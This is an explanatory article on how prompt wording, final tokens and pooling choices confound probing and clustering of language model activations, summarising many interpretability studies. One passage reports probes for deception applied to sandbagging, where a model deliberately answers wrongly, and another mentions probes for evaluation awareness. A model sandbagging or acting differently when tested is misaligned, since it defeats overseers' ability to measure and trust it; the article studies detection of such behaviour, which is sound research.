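# Nuisance variation in prompts as a confound in probing and clustering language model activations

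## What is nuisance variation in a prompt, and how can it mislead?

"What is 3+4?", "Calculate 3+4." and "3+4=" pose the same addition problem, but they differ in wording, length and final character, and each produces a different internal state in a language model. Nuisance variation means differences like these, which do not matter to the question a researcher is asking.

Nuisance variation can distort what researchers conclude from a language model's activations. Much research records a model's internal activations on a set of prompts, then trains a classifier on them or sorts them into clusters. The aim is to learn whether the model represents something, such as the result of a sum, the truth of a statement or the harmful intent behind a request. But activations also depend on wording and layout, and two groups of prompts may separate for that reason alone. Their separation is therefore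 not enough to show that the model represents the concept that distinguishes them.

### From a prompt to a vector

A language model first breaks a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) write out the standard arithmetic. Each layer adds an attention output, which brings in information from other tokens, to the token's vector, and then adds the output of a small feed-forward network. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

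Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, produces 410 hidden states for a ten-token prompt, counting the input to the first layer. Each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. Researchers usually pick one layer and apply a pooling rule to get a single vector per prompt. Some take the mean over all tokens. Others, including Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, use the final token's hidden state because it incorporates information from earlier tokens and directly supports the prediction of the next one. Under that rule, the vector for "3+4=" comes from the equals sign and the vector for "What is 3+4?" comes from the question mark.

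A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the prompt from such a vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) defines it as a direction *w* in the space of hidden states, which gives a hidden state *h* the score *w*·*h*, the sum of the numbers in *h* after each is multiplied by its weight in *w*. Two common ways to find *w* are logistic regression and the difference of means. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels. The difference of means doesn't require this fitting. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) average the hidden states of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones, which gives *w* = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

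Other methods are unsupervised, meaning they do not use the labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the overall mean and finds the directions along which the data vary most; researchers often plot the top two and look for groups. The clustering method k-means divides the vectors into a chosen number of groups to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each vector to the centre of its group. Nuisance variation misleads these unsupervised methods and trained probes under different conditions.

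### What counts as a nuisance

Which variation counts as a nuisance depends on the research question. If a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the result of a sum, the choice between "What is" and "Calculate" is a nuisance. That choice becomes the target, and the numbers become the nuisance, if the researcher wants to know whether the model distinguishes questions from commands. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) gives the example of a probe meant to measure what restaurant reviewers thought of the service. What they thought of the food is then a nuisance, even though the two opinions often go together.

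*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), a theoretical paper on deep learning, defines a nuisance more strictly, as a variable *n* that affects the data but carries no information about the task *y*, or *I*(*y*; *n*) = 0. By this definition, opinion of the food is not a nuisance, because it helps predict opinion of the service. Klein's wider definition is more useful for probing because it includes the case that most harms a trained classifier, in which a nuisance difference correlates with the label. The difference is then a confound, and a method can use it in place of the concept. For example, if every sum that equals seven is written as a question and every sum that equals eight as an equation, the question mark predicts the label as well as the arithmetic does.

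### An unrelated nuisance with high variance

Both cases are easy to compute in a toy model where each hidden state consists of two numbers. The first represents content and is +1 if the sum comes to seven and −1 if it comes to eight. The second represents the template, the fixed text around the sum, and is +3 for "What is …?" and −3 for "…=". The factor of three is arbitrary.

Suppose a researcher writes equal numbers of prompts in all four combinations. The mean is (0, 0), and the variance is 1 along the content axis and 9 along the template axis. The template therefore accounts for 90% of the total variance, and PCA, which ranks directions only by variance, returns the template axis first. K-means with two clusters also separates the prompts by template, because the squared distances to the cluster means add up to 4 when the four points are grouped by template and 36 when they are grouped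 by content. The researcher might well conclude from the plot that the model does not represent the answer, even though the example was constructed so that it does.

A trained probe classifies every prompt in these data correctly. The sevens average to (1, 0) and the eights to (−1, 0), so the template cancels out in the difference of means, which is (2, 0).

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, produced this situation in a real model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They took prompts about the sentiment of film reviews and appended either "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. PCA and two-cluster k-means had sorted the original prompts well by sentiment. On the altered prompts, their accuracy for sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, while they predicted the added word well. Some runs of contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised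 method designed to find truth (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*), also settled on the added word. Sentiment was still visible in a plot of the activations' leading components, but less prominently than the banana/shed split.

Nuisance variation can also be less contrived. Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states for simple true and false statements. When they took the hidden states from a statement's last word instead of the punctuation mark after it, the points sometimes clustered by that word. For example, all the statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false. In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model they studied, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".

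### A nuisance that goes with the label

If the researcher in the toy model writes all the sevens as questions and all the eights as equations, only the points (1, 3) and (−1, −3) remain, and the difference of means becomes (2, 6). Logistic regression finds the same direction if it maximizes the margin between the two points. The probe correctly classifies every training prompt and every held-out prompt written the same way. The groupings from PCA and k-means also match the labels, so these unsupervised methods don't reveal the confound.

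Swapping the templates exposes the problem. The table gives the probe's score for each combination of content and template, where a positive score means "seven". The last column covers a milder case, in which content and template agree in 55% of the training prompts.

| Content, template | All four combinations equally common: *w* = (2, 0) | Each answer has its own template: *w* = (2, 6) | Agreement in 55% of prompts: *w* = (2, 0.6) |
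|---|---|---|---|
| seven, question (+1, +3) | 2 | 20 | 3.8 |
| seven, equation (+1, −3) | 2 | −16 | 0.2 |
| eight, question (−1, +3) | −2 | 16 | −0.2 |
| eight, equation (−1, −3) | −2 | −20 | −3.8 |

The probe trained on the confounded set misclassifies both swapped cases by a wide margin. Content still contributes 2 points to the score in the correct direction, but the template contributes 18 in the wrong direction.

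A partial confound can also mislead. If content and template agree in a share ρ of the prompts, the difference of means is (2, 6(2ρ − 1)), and it misclassifies every swapped prompt once ρ exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. The failure is harder to see just below that threshold. At 55%, the probe ranks every seven above every eight, so its AUROC is 1 even on a test set with all four combinations. But changing the template moves the score by 3.6, nearly as much as the 4 points from changing the answer.

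Klein makes the same point more generally. If the target *T* and the nuisance *N* are each 0 or 1, the scores *T* and *T* + α*N*, with α strictly between 0 and 1, both have an AUROC of 1 for the target. However, only the second score changes when only the nuisance changes. A perfect AUROC therefore cannot establish that a score measures the target alone.

Klein trained several kinds of linear probe on artificial hidden states, each made by adding a target vector, a nuisance vector and noise. With the two vectors at right angles, flipping the nuisance had almost no net effect on the score if target and nuisance were independent in the training data, but moved it by about three quarters of the gap between the target classes if they agreed in 90% of cases. Real activations gave a similar pattern in most of Klein's settings, with smaller shifts in some. Even a nuisance with no natural link to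 the concept can become a confound through the choice of training examples. For example, people use the first person about equally often in positive and negative product reviews, but Klein selected training reviews so that first person and negative sentiment went together 90% of the time. Adding or removing a first-person reference then shifted the typical accurate probe's score by 12% to 17% of the gap between the classes.

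Often nobody makes that choice deliberately. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) followed a common design in which each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, with deductive questions from one, inductive from another, and abductive (finding the best explanation) from a third. Their probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily did the same, because the two sets of labels are identical. Accuracy fell to chance after they subtracted from the activations whatever a regression on source, number of answer options and response length could predict. But because source and reasoning type coincide, the subtraction would also have removed any real difference in reasoning, so the design cannot show whether the probe detects reasoning.

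Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already asked whether a high probe score reflects the representation or the probe's own ability to learn. They compared each probe's score with its performance on control tasks that it could solve only by memorising. Belinkov (2021), in the survey *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to do better in this comparison than more complex ones. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, but they can still be confounded, since they can pick up a template as readily as an answer. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that it is difficult to train any classifier that uses no features spuriously correlated with its label. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that probe accuracy has meaning only relative to a declared control.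 A low score is also weak evidence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not recover the property at that layer and token.

### The additive model

A slightly larger version of the toy model is a convenient way to think about real activations:

hidden state = mean + content + wording + interaction + noise

The mean is the average activation over all prompts. The content term for "seven" is the average over every prompt whose answer is seven, minus the mean. The wording term for a template is the average over every prompt that uses that template, minus the mean. These averages separate content from wording only if each answer appears equally often in each template. If every answer has its own template, the two terms are the same vector and can't be separated.

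This scheme is called a two-way analysis of variance. Song and Zhong use a version of it to split hidden states into a part that depends on the token's position, a part that depends on the text, and a remainder.

The interaction is what a particular combination of content and wording adds beyond the usual effects of each. If changing the answer from seven to eight moves the hidden state in the same direction, and equally far, after "=" and after "?", there is no interaction, as in the toy model. If the change points in different directions after the two symbols, there is an interaction, and a probe trained on equations may fail on questions even though the model represents the answer in both. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*" separated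 along the opposite direction. A difference of means over both forms would largely cancel out. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two forms shared a direction.

Interactions seem to be common. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the additive scheme to words in different grammatical roles, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They found an interaction in all six pretrained models they tested, and it grew from layer to layer. They also trained small networks on an artificial language that had no interaction. The nonlinear networks still developed a very small but measurable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the roughly 5% expected from false positives.

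The content and wording terms are at right angles in the toy example, but the model does not require this. Dasgupta and colleagues treat changes of meaning and changes of phrasing as only approximately distinct directions that may overlap. Overlap is a problem even when the training set is balanced. In Klein's artificial data, a probe's score moved more with the nuisance as the target and nuisance vectors became more closely aligned, while its AUROC hardly changed.

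The noise term covers all other differences between prompts with the same content and wording label, such as which two numbers make up the seven. It does not refer to randomness inside the model. To separate noise from the interaction, a researcher needs several prompts per combination. Houghton and colleagues divide theirs into halves and check what recurs, since a real interaction shows up in both halves and noise does not. Which kind of extra data will help depends on whether the variation comes from noise or the interaction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's internal recognition that someone is testing it, and found that much of the variation in their scores came from an interaction between the model and the wording of the prompts that defined the probe. More test items would average away noise, but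 only more wordings reduced this interaction.

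## How do wording and final tokens get into the hidden state?

The additive model treats wording as one vector added to the content. In a transformer, that vector builds up over many layers. The final token contributes its embedding at the start, attention adds information from earlier words, and the last layers add information used to predict the next token. How much wording a probe or clustering method picks up therefore depends on which layer and tokens the activations come from.

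### The final token and its position

The vector that a token starts with, called its embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. At the last position of "3+4=", the hidden state after *n* layers is

*h* = *e*("=") + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

where *e*("=") is the embedding of the equals sign and each *u* is the total that one layer adds. For "3+4?", the sum starts with *e*("?") instead. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ at this position only by *e*("=") − *e*("?"), and "3+4=" has exactly the same vector as "5+9=". Later layers can make the initial difference relatively small by adding larger vectors, but it stays in the sum unless some layer adds its opposite.

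A token's position can leave a similar trace in the hidden state. GPT-2 and the original transformer add a position vector to each token's embedding. Llama and Qwen models instead encode position inside the attention step, so it reaches the residual stream less directly.

An older experiment shows that activations can correlate across paraphrases largely because the sentences share positions and words, rather than meaning. Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, studied an English–German translation model that adds position vectors. They paired active sentences such as "She took the book" with passive versions such as "The book was taken by her", averaged the hidden states over each sentence's words, and correlated the activations across pairs. Many correlations were strong, but strong correlations also appeared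 between the original sentences and random token sequences of the same length. The paraphrases differed in length by only about two tokens, so their position vectors were nearly the same. Shared words explained much of the rest, since a sentence also correlated strongly with a copy of itself without the position vectors. When neither words nor positions were shared, little correlation remained.

Patel and colleagues attributed the persistence of position to the residual stream, because the effect was missing from activations inside a layer, before the model adds them to that stream. Their numbers may not carry over to models that handle position differently, but the problem applies to any comparison of prompts with unequal lengths. *StateSwap* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, avoids it by giving all its instructions the same number of tokens, so the token under study is at the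 same position in both conditions.

### What attention adds

In GPT, Llama and Qwen models, each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it, so only the final token can draw on the whole prompt. Even then, the information may not reach it until the later layers.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, traced when the last token receives the information it needs to add three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They replaced each token's hidden state with its average over other sums that had the same token in the same place. This erased information about the sum's other numbers but kept general information, such as the fact that the prompt was a sum. Accuracy stayed high when they did this for the first 15 layers and collapsed when they extended it to a sixteenth. After the first 15 layers, the last token needed to draw on the other tokens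 in only two layers. In the remaining layers, it completed the calculation using only itself and the first token of the prompt, a special marker. With these restrictions, the model still gave the right answer to 99.5% of the additions that the full model got right, but only to 71% of two-number multiplications.

For at least these additions, the state at the equals sign doesn't need to contain the numbers until about halfway through the model. A researcher who clusters final-token states from an earlier layer could easily find groups based on the symbol and the type of task. The numbers may still be present in those earlier layers, because a model can carry information before it uses it.

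Attention brings information from the template, as well as the numbers, into the final hidden state. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh, 2023) showed how to split this state exactly into a sum of contributions, one for each input token. In "What is 3+4?", for example, the words "What" and "is" each have their own term in the vector at the question mark. When Oh removed individual contributions to see how the next-word prediction changed, the words that mattered most were those that often occur together with the next word, while syntactic links mattered less. Rephrasing a prompt can therefore alter the contributions that the model relies on most, even if the meaning stays the same.

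Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Microscope* that punctuation marks and articles also carry a surprising amount of information about the preceding text, and that deleting such tokens lowered performance on two benchmarks. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports an even stronger dependence in GPT-2. The model still answered questions well when all tokens except full stops and question marks were set to zero in one of the later layers, and setting only those marks to zero made performance collapse. DeepSeek and Gemma models did not show this pattern. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at three layers but never both sufficient and necessary. Replacing a question mark with an equals sign may therefore change where a model gathers context, and how much this matters varies between models.

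Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a model almost certainly can't discard a prompt's wording altogether, at least if it has a standard architecture, randomly initialised weights and ordinary training. Two different prompts then have different last-token states with probability one. The proof shows that the states are smooth enough functions of the model's weights that two prompts share a state either for all possible weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts end differently, the proof uses weights that leave the final token's embedding and position unchanged through every layer. If they differ only earlier, it uses an attention head that copies the first mismatched token to the end.

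Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. The result rules out complete erasure of the differences between prompts, but it does not show how large the remaining differences are. They could be too small to affect a probe.

### Why the ending matters to the next token

Developers train language models to predict the next token. The model converts its final-layer hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The same hidden state always gives the same scores, so two prompts that lead to different predictions must have different final-layer states.

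"3+4=", "3+4?" and "3+4 is" plausibly lead to different next tokens. After the equals sign, the natural next token is "7". A question mark may lead to a line break or the first word of a full sentence, and "is" may lead to a space or the word "seven". The model can represent the number seven in all three cases, but its last layers also have to prepare these different tokens. *Future Lens* (2023) trained linear models to predict tokens further ahead from a single hidden state and found that the state contains information about them. The answer may therefore be readable at the question mark even if the model's next output is a line break. Whether arithmetic prompts cluster by answer or by form depends, as in the toy model, on which part of the vector varies more.

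In chat models, the prompt usually doesn't end with the user's last character, because the chat template adds tokens that close the user's message and open the assistant's reply. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which studies three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, takes the hidden state from the last of these tokens. Within each model, every prompt therefore ends with the same token, at the point where the reply should begin. The final token's embedding is then the same for every prompt, but differences in the user's wording still affect the hidden state through attention.

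The tokens around the end of the message may also represent different things. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares clusters of hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the template tokens that follow. Its prompts include harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, because harmfulness and refusal would otherwise go together. It concludes that models encode the two separately. Moving a probe for harmful requests by a few tokens may therefore change what it measures.

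### How similarity changes with depth

Researchers can isolate one surface effect by changing how a text splits into tokens without changing its meaning. Code is convenient for this because extra spaces often don't change what a program does. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of ".factorial", which one tokeniser splits into ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the dot, the tokens become "." and " factorial".

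They applied 24 rewrite rules of this kind, some adding spaces and others changing the style of variable names. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the last token in each altered stretch before and after the change. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was almost 0 at the input, rose and usually levelled off in the middle layers, and fell again at the output. This fits the path described above, since the input holds the tokens' own embeddings and the output is shaped by the next token.

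Two spacing rules were exceptions, with low similarity even in the middle layers. One added a space inside empty brackets, and the other added a space between a closing bracket and a full stop. On GitHub, the altered forms were less than 0.2% as common as the originals, the lowest ratios among the rules Li and colleagues could check. A model may treat two versions as equivalent only if it has seen enough of both, but two rules are too few to establish this.

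Hidden states can still carry information about wording when their similarity in the middle layers is high. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 differ by about 32% of their length, and a linear probe can exploit that difference if it points in the same direction across many prompts. Li and colleagues found signs of such regularity. They subtracted the original state from the altered one at a middle layer and plotted the differences with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other. The differences formed distinct groups by rewrite rule.

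Training also affects how far the versions converge. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, compared the hidden states of common English words under their usual tokenisation and under 50 random alternatives. For example, "revolution" may be a single token or the sequence "re", "v", "ol", "ution". They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles. Fine-tuning with randomly varied tokenisation brought the versions closer together than in the original model, especially in the deeper layers, but fine-tuning with the usual tokenisation did not. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee convergence with depth, and a researcher can't assume that formatting won't affect the middle layers of a new model.

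Similarity figures also need a baseline from the same model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that last-token states from different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A similarity of 0.8 between two paraphrases would be notable in the Llama model but no higher than for unrelated prompts in the Pythia model.

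### Last token or mean?

Last-token pooling makes the result depend heavily on how the prompt ends. Mean pooling reduces this dependence but weights the template by its length. If 20 template tokens surround a five-token sum, the template makes up 80% of the average. With two template tokens, it makes up 29%.

The template tokens before the sum also can't receive information from it, so their hidden states are the same whatever the numbers are. They add a fixed vector for each template, which belongs to the wording term of the additive model.

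A few extremely large activations make the problem worse. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes these "massive activations" as outliers that appear only in intermediate layers and are often several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They often occur at the first token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), one layer abruptly amplifies that token's vector, which becomes nearly the same for every input.

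A very long first-token vector can dominate the average of a prompt's token vectors. Suppose two ten-token prompts share a first-token vector of length 1,000, and their other vectors have length 10 and are all at right angles to it and to one another. The nine other vectors in each prompt add up to a vector of length 30, so the cosine similarity of the two averages is 1,000² / (1,000² + 30²), or 0.999, although the prompts have nothing else in common. The average also depends on token count, because the first token contributes a vector of length 100 to the average of a ten-token prompt and 50 to that of a twenty-token prompt, far more than the other tokens contribute. Cosine similarity ignores this difference in length, but PCA and k-means would mostly sort the prompts by token count.

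*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem. Averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. The remedy was to leave the first position out of the average, which removes the outlier. The remaining template tokens still influence the average in proportion to their number.

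Format can also affect activations averaged over a model's response. In 2026, a researcher described an informal test of this on an online forum. The researcher had earlier trained linear probes to detect deception in role-playing responses, then applied them to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. The probes' AUROC across five models was between 0.157 and 0.273, so they tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The role-playing data was free dialogue and the sandbagging data was structured multiple-choice answers, and the researcher suspected that averaging over whole responses had made the probes sensitive to this difference.

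The follow-up used 912 sandbagging examples and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It compared a probe trained on activations averaged over the whole response with one trained on activations averaged over the last four tokens. It also replaced each response with one fixed sentence that stated the same answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
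| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the original responses, changing the pooling rule alone moved the probe from a strong reversal to slightly better than chance. The fixed sentence improved the probe's performance under one rule and worsened it under the other. These two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and the difference barely moved after the researcher corrected a formatting error in the training responses.

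These results support the suspicion that pooling mattered, but they do not show that format caused the reversal, because the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that led to a response being labeled deceptive. Removing only the formatting tags had made no meaningful difference in exploratory tests on other models, and on Gemma-2-9B the fixed sentence had almost no effect when averaging over the whole response. The labels were also confounded with the source of the questions, since a score based only on which dataset a question came from reached an AUC of 0.946. The main test covered one model and one replacement sentence.

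One result nevertheless supports averaging over generated text. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. They measured how well similarities between the captions' hidden states matched similarities between a vision model's representations of the corresponding images. Averages over 128 generated tokens had an alignment score of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for prompt tokens. The average over generated tokens also scored higher than any single generated token.

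Averaging the prompt tokens brought no such gain and worked about as well as using the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to information flowing only forward through the text. Early prompt tokens contain nothing from the words after them, so including them can dilute the average, whereas generated tokens all come after the complete prompt. The gap between 0.410 and 0.184 may partly reflect the choice of layer, since the main comparisons used the final layer and prompt tokens gave better results at intermediate layers.

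Hidden states can align better with images and still be sensitive to wording. Inserting "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a response sharply raised alignment at those tokens, although the phrase contains no information about the scene. If such phrases are more common in responses to one group of prompts, an average over generated tokens can separate the groups by how the model begins its answer.

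## Do hidden states group questions by answer or by form?

An informal online essay reports a test of this question on LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. The prompts were arithmetic problems that began with "What is" and had an answer of 4 or 7. In a PCA plot of the hidden states at layer 13, the points grouped by the order of the operations in the problem rather than by answer, and one cluster held problems ending in "+1". The plot's two components explained 56% of the variance.

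The plot suggests that form dominated at that layer, but it doesn't suggest that the answer was missing. It leaves out 44% of the variance, and in the toy model a trained probe classifies every prompt correctly even though the answer accounts for only 10% of the variance. Layer 13 may also be too early to find the answer. LLaMA-7B and Llama-3-8B both have 32 layers, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B the last token did not need to draw on the numbers until about halfway through. The models differ, so this is only a hint that the sum may have been unfinished at layer 13.

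The essay does not explain the "+1" cluster. The shared ending may have pulled these points together, much as statements ending in "China" clustered in Marks and Tegmark's plots. The model might equally treat adding one as a special operation, wherever the 1 appears. Comparing "What is 3+1" with "What is 1+3" would help separate these explanations, because both have the same numbers and result, but only the first ends in "+1".

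These problems grouped by form even though they all shared a template with the opening "What is". The sums inside the template still differed in form.

### One template, one operation

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used prompts that left much less room for such differences. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, 800 additions in the form "a+b=", with three-digit addends and sums below 1,000. They took the hidden state at the equals sign, ran PCA at every layer and coloured the points by the hundreds digit of the correct result. The colours were mixed at layer 15, but at layer 25 the points formed clusters by digit, arranged roughly in a circle.

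The template cannot have produced these clusters. In the additive model, every prompt has the same wording term, which disappears when PCA subtracts the mean. The final token is always "=", and the prompts have equal length because Gemma's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits. The order of operations cannot explain the clusters either, since each prompt has only one operation.

The circle explains why some probes worked better than others. Sun and colleagues tried to predict the digit with a single linear score, rounded to the nearest whole number, and this worked poorly at every layer. Such a score requires the digits to lie in order along a line, but on a circle 9 is next to 0. Logistic regression doesn't require this order because it has a separate direction for each digit. It reached about 92% in the last few layers when predicting the digit the model was about to write. A probe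 that projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads off the angle also reached about 92%. A researcher who had tried only the first probe might have concluded that the model did not represent the digit.

However, the hundreds digit is also the token the model must produce after "=", because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. Clusters by digit near the output could therefore reflect preparation for that token rather than a more general representation of the sum. To distinguish these possibilities, Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct digit on a set in which the model got half the answers wrong. A probe that read only the upcoming token would be right about half the time, but their probes exceeded 90% accuracy in the late layers.

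A probe could reach this accuracy by reading the addends and doing the sum itself. For example, the hundreds digit of 327+471 is just 3+4, because there is no carry. Sun and colleagues found that small neural-network probes could read the addends' digits at layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, but that probes could not predict the result well until much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the addends were available. Sun and colleagues concluded that the probes more plausibly refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model has already computed.

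They then trained detectors to predict whether the model's digit would be correct. Most were more than 90% accurate in the later layers, compared with 50% for always guessing the same class.

None of this shows that the hidden states for "What is 327+471?" and "327+471=" would be close together. Data from a single template can't separate the content term from the interaction between content and form, so a direction that separates sevens from eights may do so only in that template. Testing whether it holds across forms requires at least two forms of the same problem.

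Sun and colleagues took a step towards such a test with word problems. They selected addition-only problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions, and prompted the model to write each intermediate step in the form "<a+b=c>". Error detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, close to the accuracy of detectors trained on the steps themselves. The detectors therefore did not depend on the original context, since the sums now appeared within a story and a chain of reasoning. But the sums were still written as equations, and the hidden states were still taken from the equals sign.

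### Which part of the sum?

Even with the wording fixed, a cluster labelled "7" might reflect some other feature that usually occurs with a 7. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in three models that added or multiplied numbers up to 99. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-J and Llama families and had six to eight billion parameters. The researchers used one fixed prompt ending in a problem such as "23 × 17 =" and, like Sun and colleagues, read the hidden state at the final equals sign.

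In this example the last digit of the answer, 391, is 1. It follows from 3 × 7 = 21, which also determines the carry, 2. A probe for the answer's last digit can therefore succeed by reading the product 21. Kumar and colleagues call the answer digit, the product and the carry related concepts, and they test four claims about each concept in turn:

1. The concept is decodable. They average the hidden states for each value, such as each digit from 0 to 9, and keep the directions along which these averages differ more than under 1,000 random shuffles of the labels.
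2. The averages and the points around them follow a particular shape, such as a circle or a helix. A shape counts only if the data support it about 150 times better than a smooth curve with no repeating pattern.
3. The shape belongs to the concept. They remove the directions of its related concepts from the hidden states and fit the shapes again. If the evidence for the shape rises, the concept "owns" it. Otherwise the concept "inherits" it.
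4. The model uses the shape, so that intervening on it changes the output.

They ran these tests for each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing. Without preprocessing, 89% of the combinations passed the first test. But 78% to 91% of concept pairs had directions closer together than expected by chance, so a successful probe for one concept was often partly a probe for another. Of the 1,330 combinations that received a verdict on ownership, 81% inherited their shape, and only 46 passed all four tests.

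The 81% figure depends partly on how arithmetic works. The average for each answer digit is a weighted mean of the averages for the products that end in it. For example, the average for 1 combines those for 1, 21 and 81. Removing the products' directions therefore also removes the answer digit's, so inheritance is the expected outcome for this digit, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The model may still use an inherited shape, since inherited and owned shapes changed the output about equally often. The result is thus better evidence of how entangled the quantities in a calculation are than of what the model fails to represent.

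Kumar and colleagues also controlled for the next-token problem. Near the output, the hidden state turns towards the direction that the model uses to score the answer token, so they removed that direction in one preprocessing setting. They state that all their conclusions apply only to one prompt and to problems that the model solved.

Answer groups may also have more internal structure than a cluster plot shows. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several numbers and takes a hidden state as the model writes each digit. It reports that states sharing a raw sum lie along a continuous path, anchored by the digit and shifted by a continuous carry value. On this account, off-by-one errors occur when noise pushes the carry value over a threshold and the model writes a neighbouring digit. If so, sorting the states into digit clusters would divide up a quantity that varies continuously,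 and states for two problems with the same answer digit could be far apart because of the carry.

### The same arithmetic in words and symbols

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, varied the form of their prompts, using six types. Brain imaging has found different patterns of activity for language and some kinds of reasoning, and they asked whether language models similarly keep language and arithmetic apart.

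| Type | Example or description | Role |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 500 texts in five languages | Language |
| Questions with a numerical answer | "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" | Language |
| Equations | "3*1-2=?" | Arithmetic |
| Equations in words | "three times one minus two equals?" | Arithmetic |
| Facts inside equations | "{the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=?" | Test case |
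| Word problems | GSM8K questions | Test case |

They took the last token's hidden state from three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. They ended most prompts in "?" so that a classifier could not tell language from arithmetic by the final token alone. A linear classifier trained on the first four types separated language from arithmetic with 100% accuracy on held-out prompts at every layer of Gemma-2-9b after the embeddings.

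Separation did not reach 100% at the embedding layer, and Kisako and colleagues take this as evidence that token differences alone do not explain the later separation. But this argument covers only the last token, whose embedding is the same in every prompt ending in the same "?". The first attention layer can then bring in information about digits, operators and words such as "times" from earlier in the prompt. Perfect separation after a single layer is easier to attribute to this vocabulary than to arithmetic, which emerges much later in the models that Mamidanna and Sun studied.

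Spelling the equations out removes the digits, the most obvious cue, but leaves others. Unlike the general text, the spelled-out equations use a small set of number words and operators, and in the English version they always end in "equals?". The same kind of classifier also separated the symbolic equations from the spelled-out ones with 100% accuracy. Both sets contain the same sums, so by this test the models distinguish the form of a sum as accurately as they distinguish arithmetic from language.

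Perfectly separable clusters can be close together or far apart, so Kisako and colleagues also compared distances within clusters to distances between them. They found the general text about as far from the spelled-out equations as from the symbolic ones, even though the general text and the spelled-out equations share an alphabet. This weakens the simplest surface explanation, that prompts lie close together when they use the same characters, but it does not rule out an effect of vocabulary or sentence pattern.

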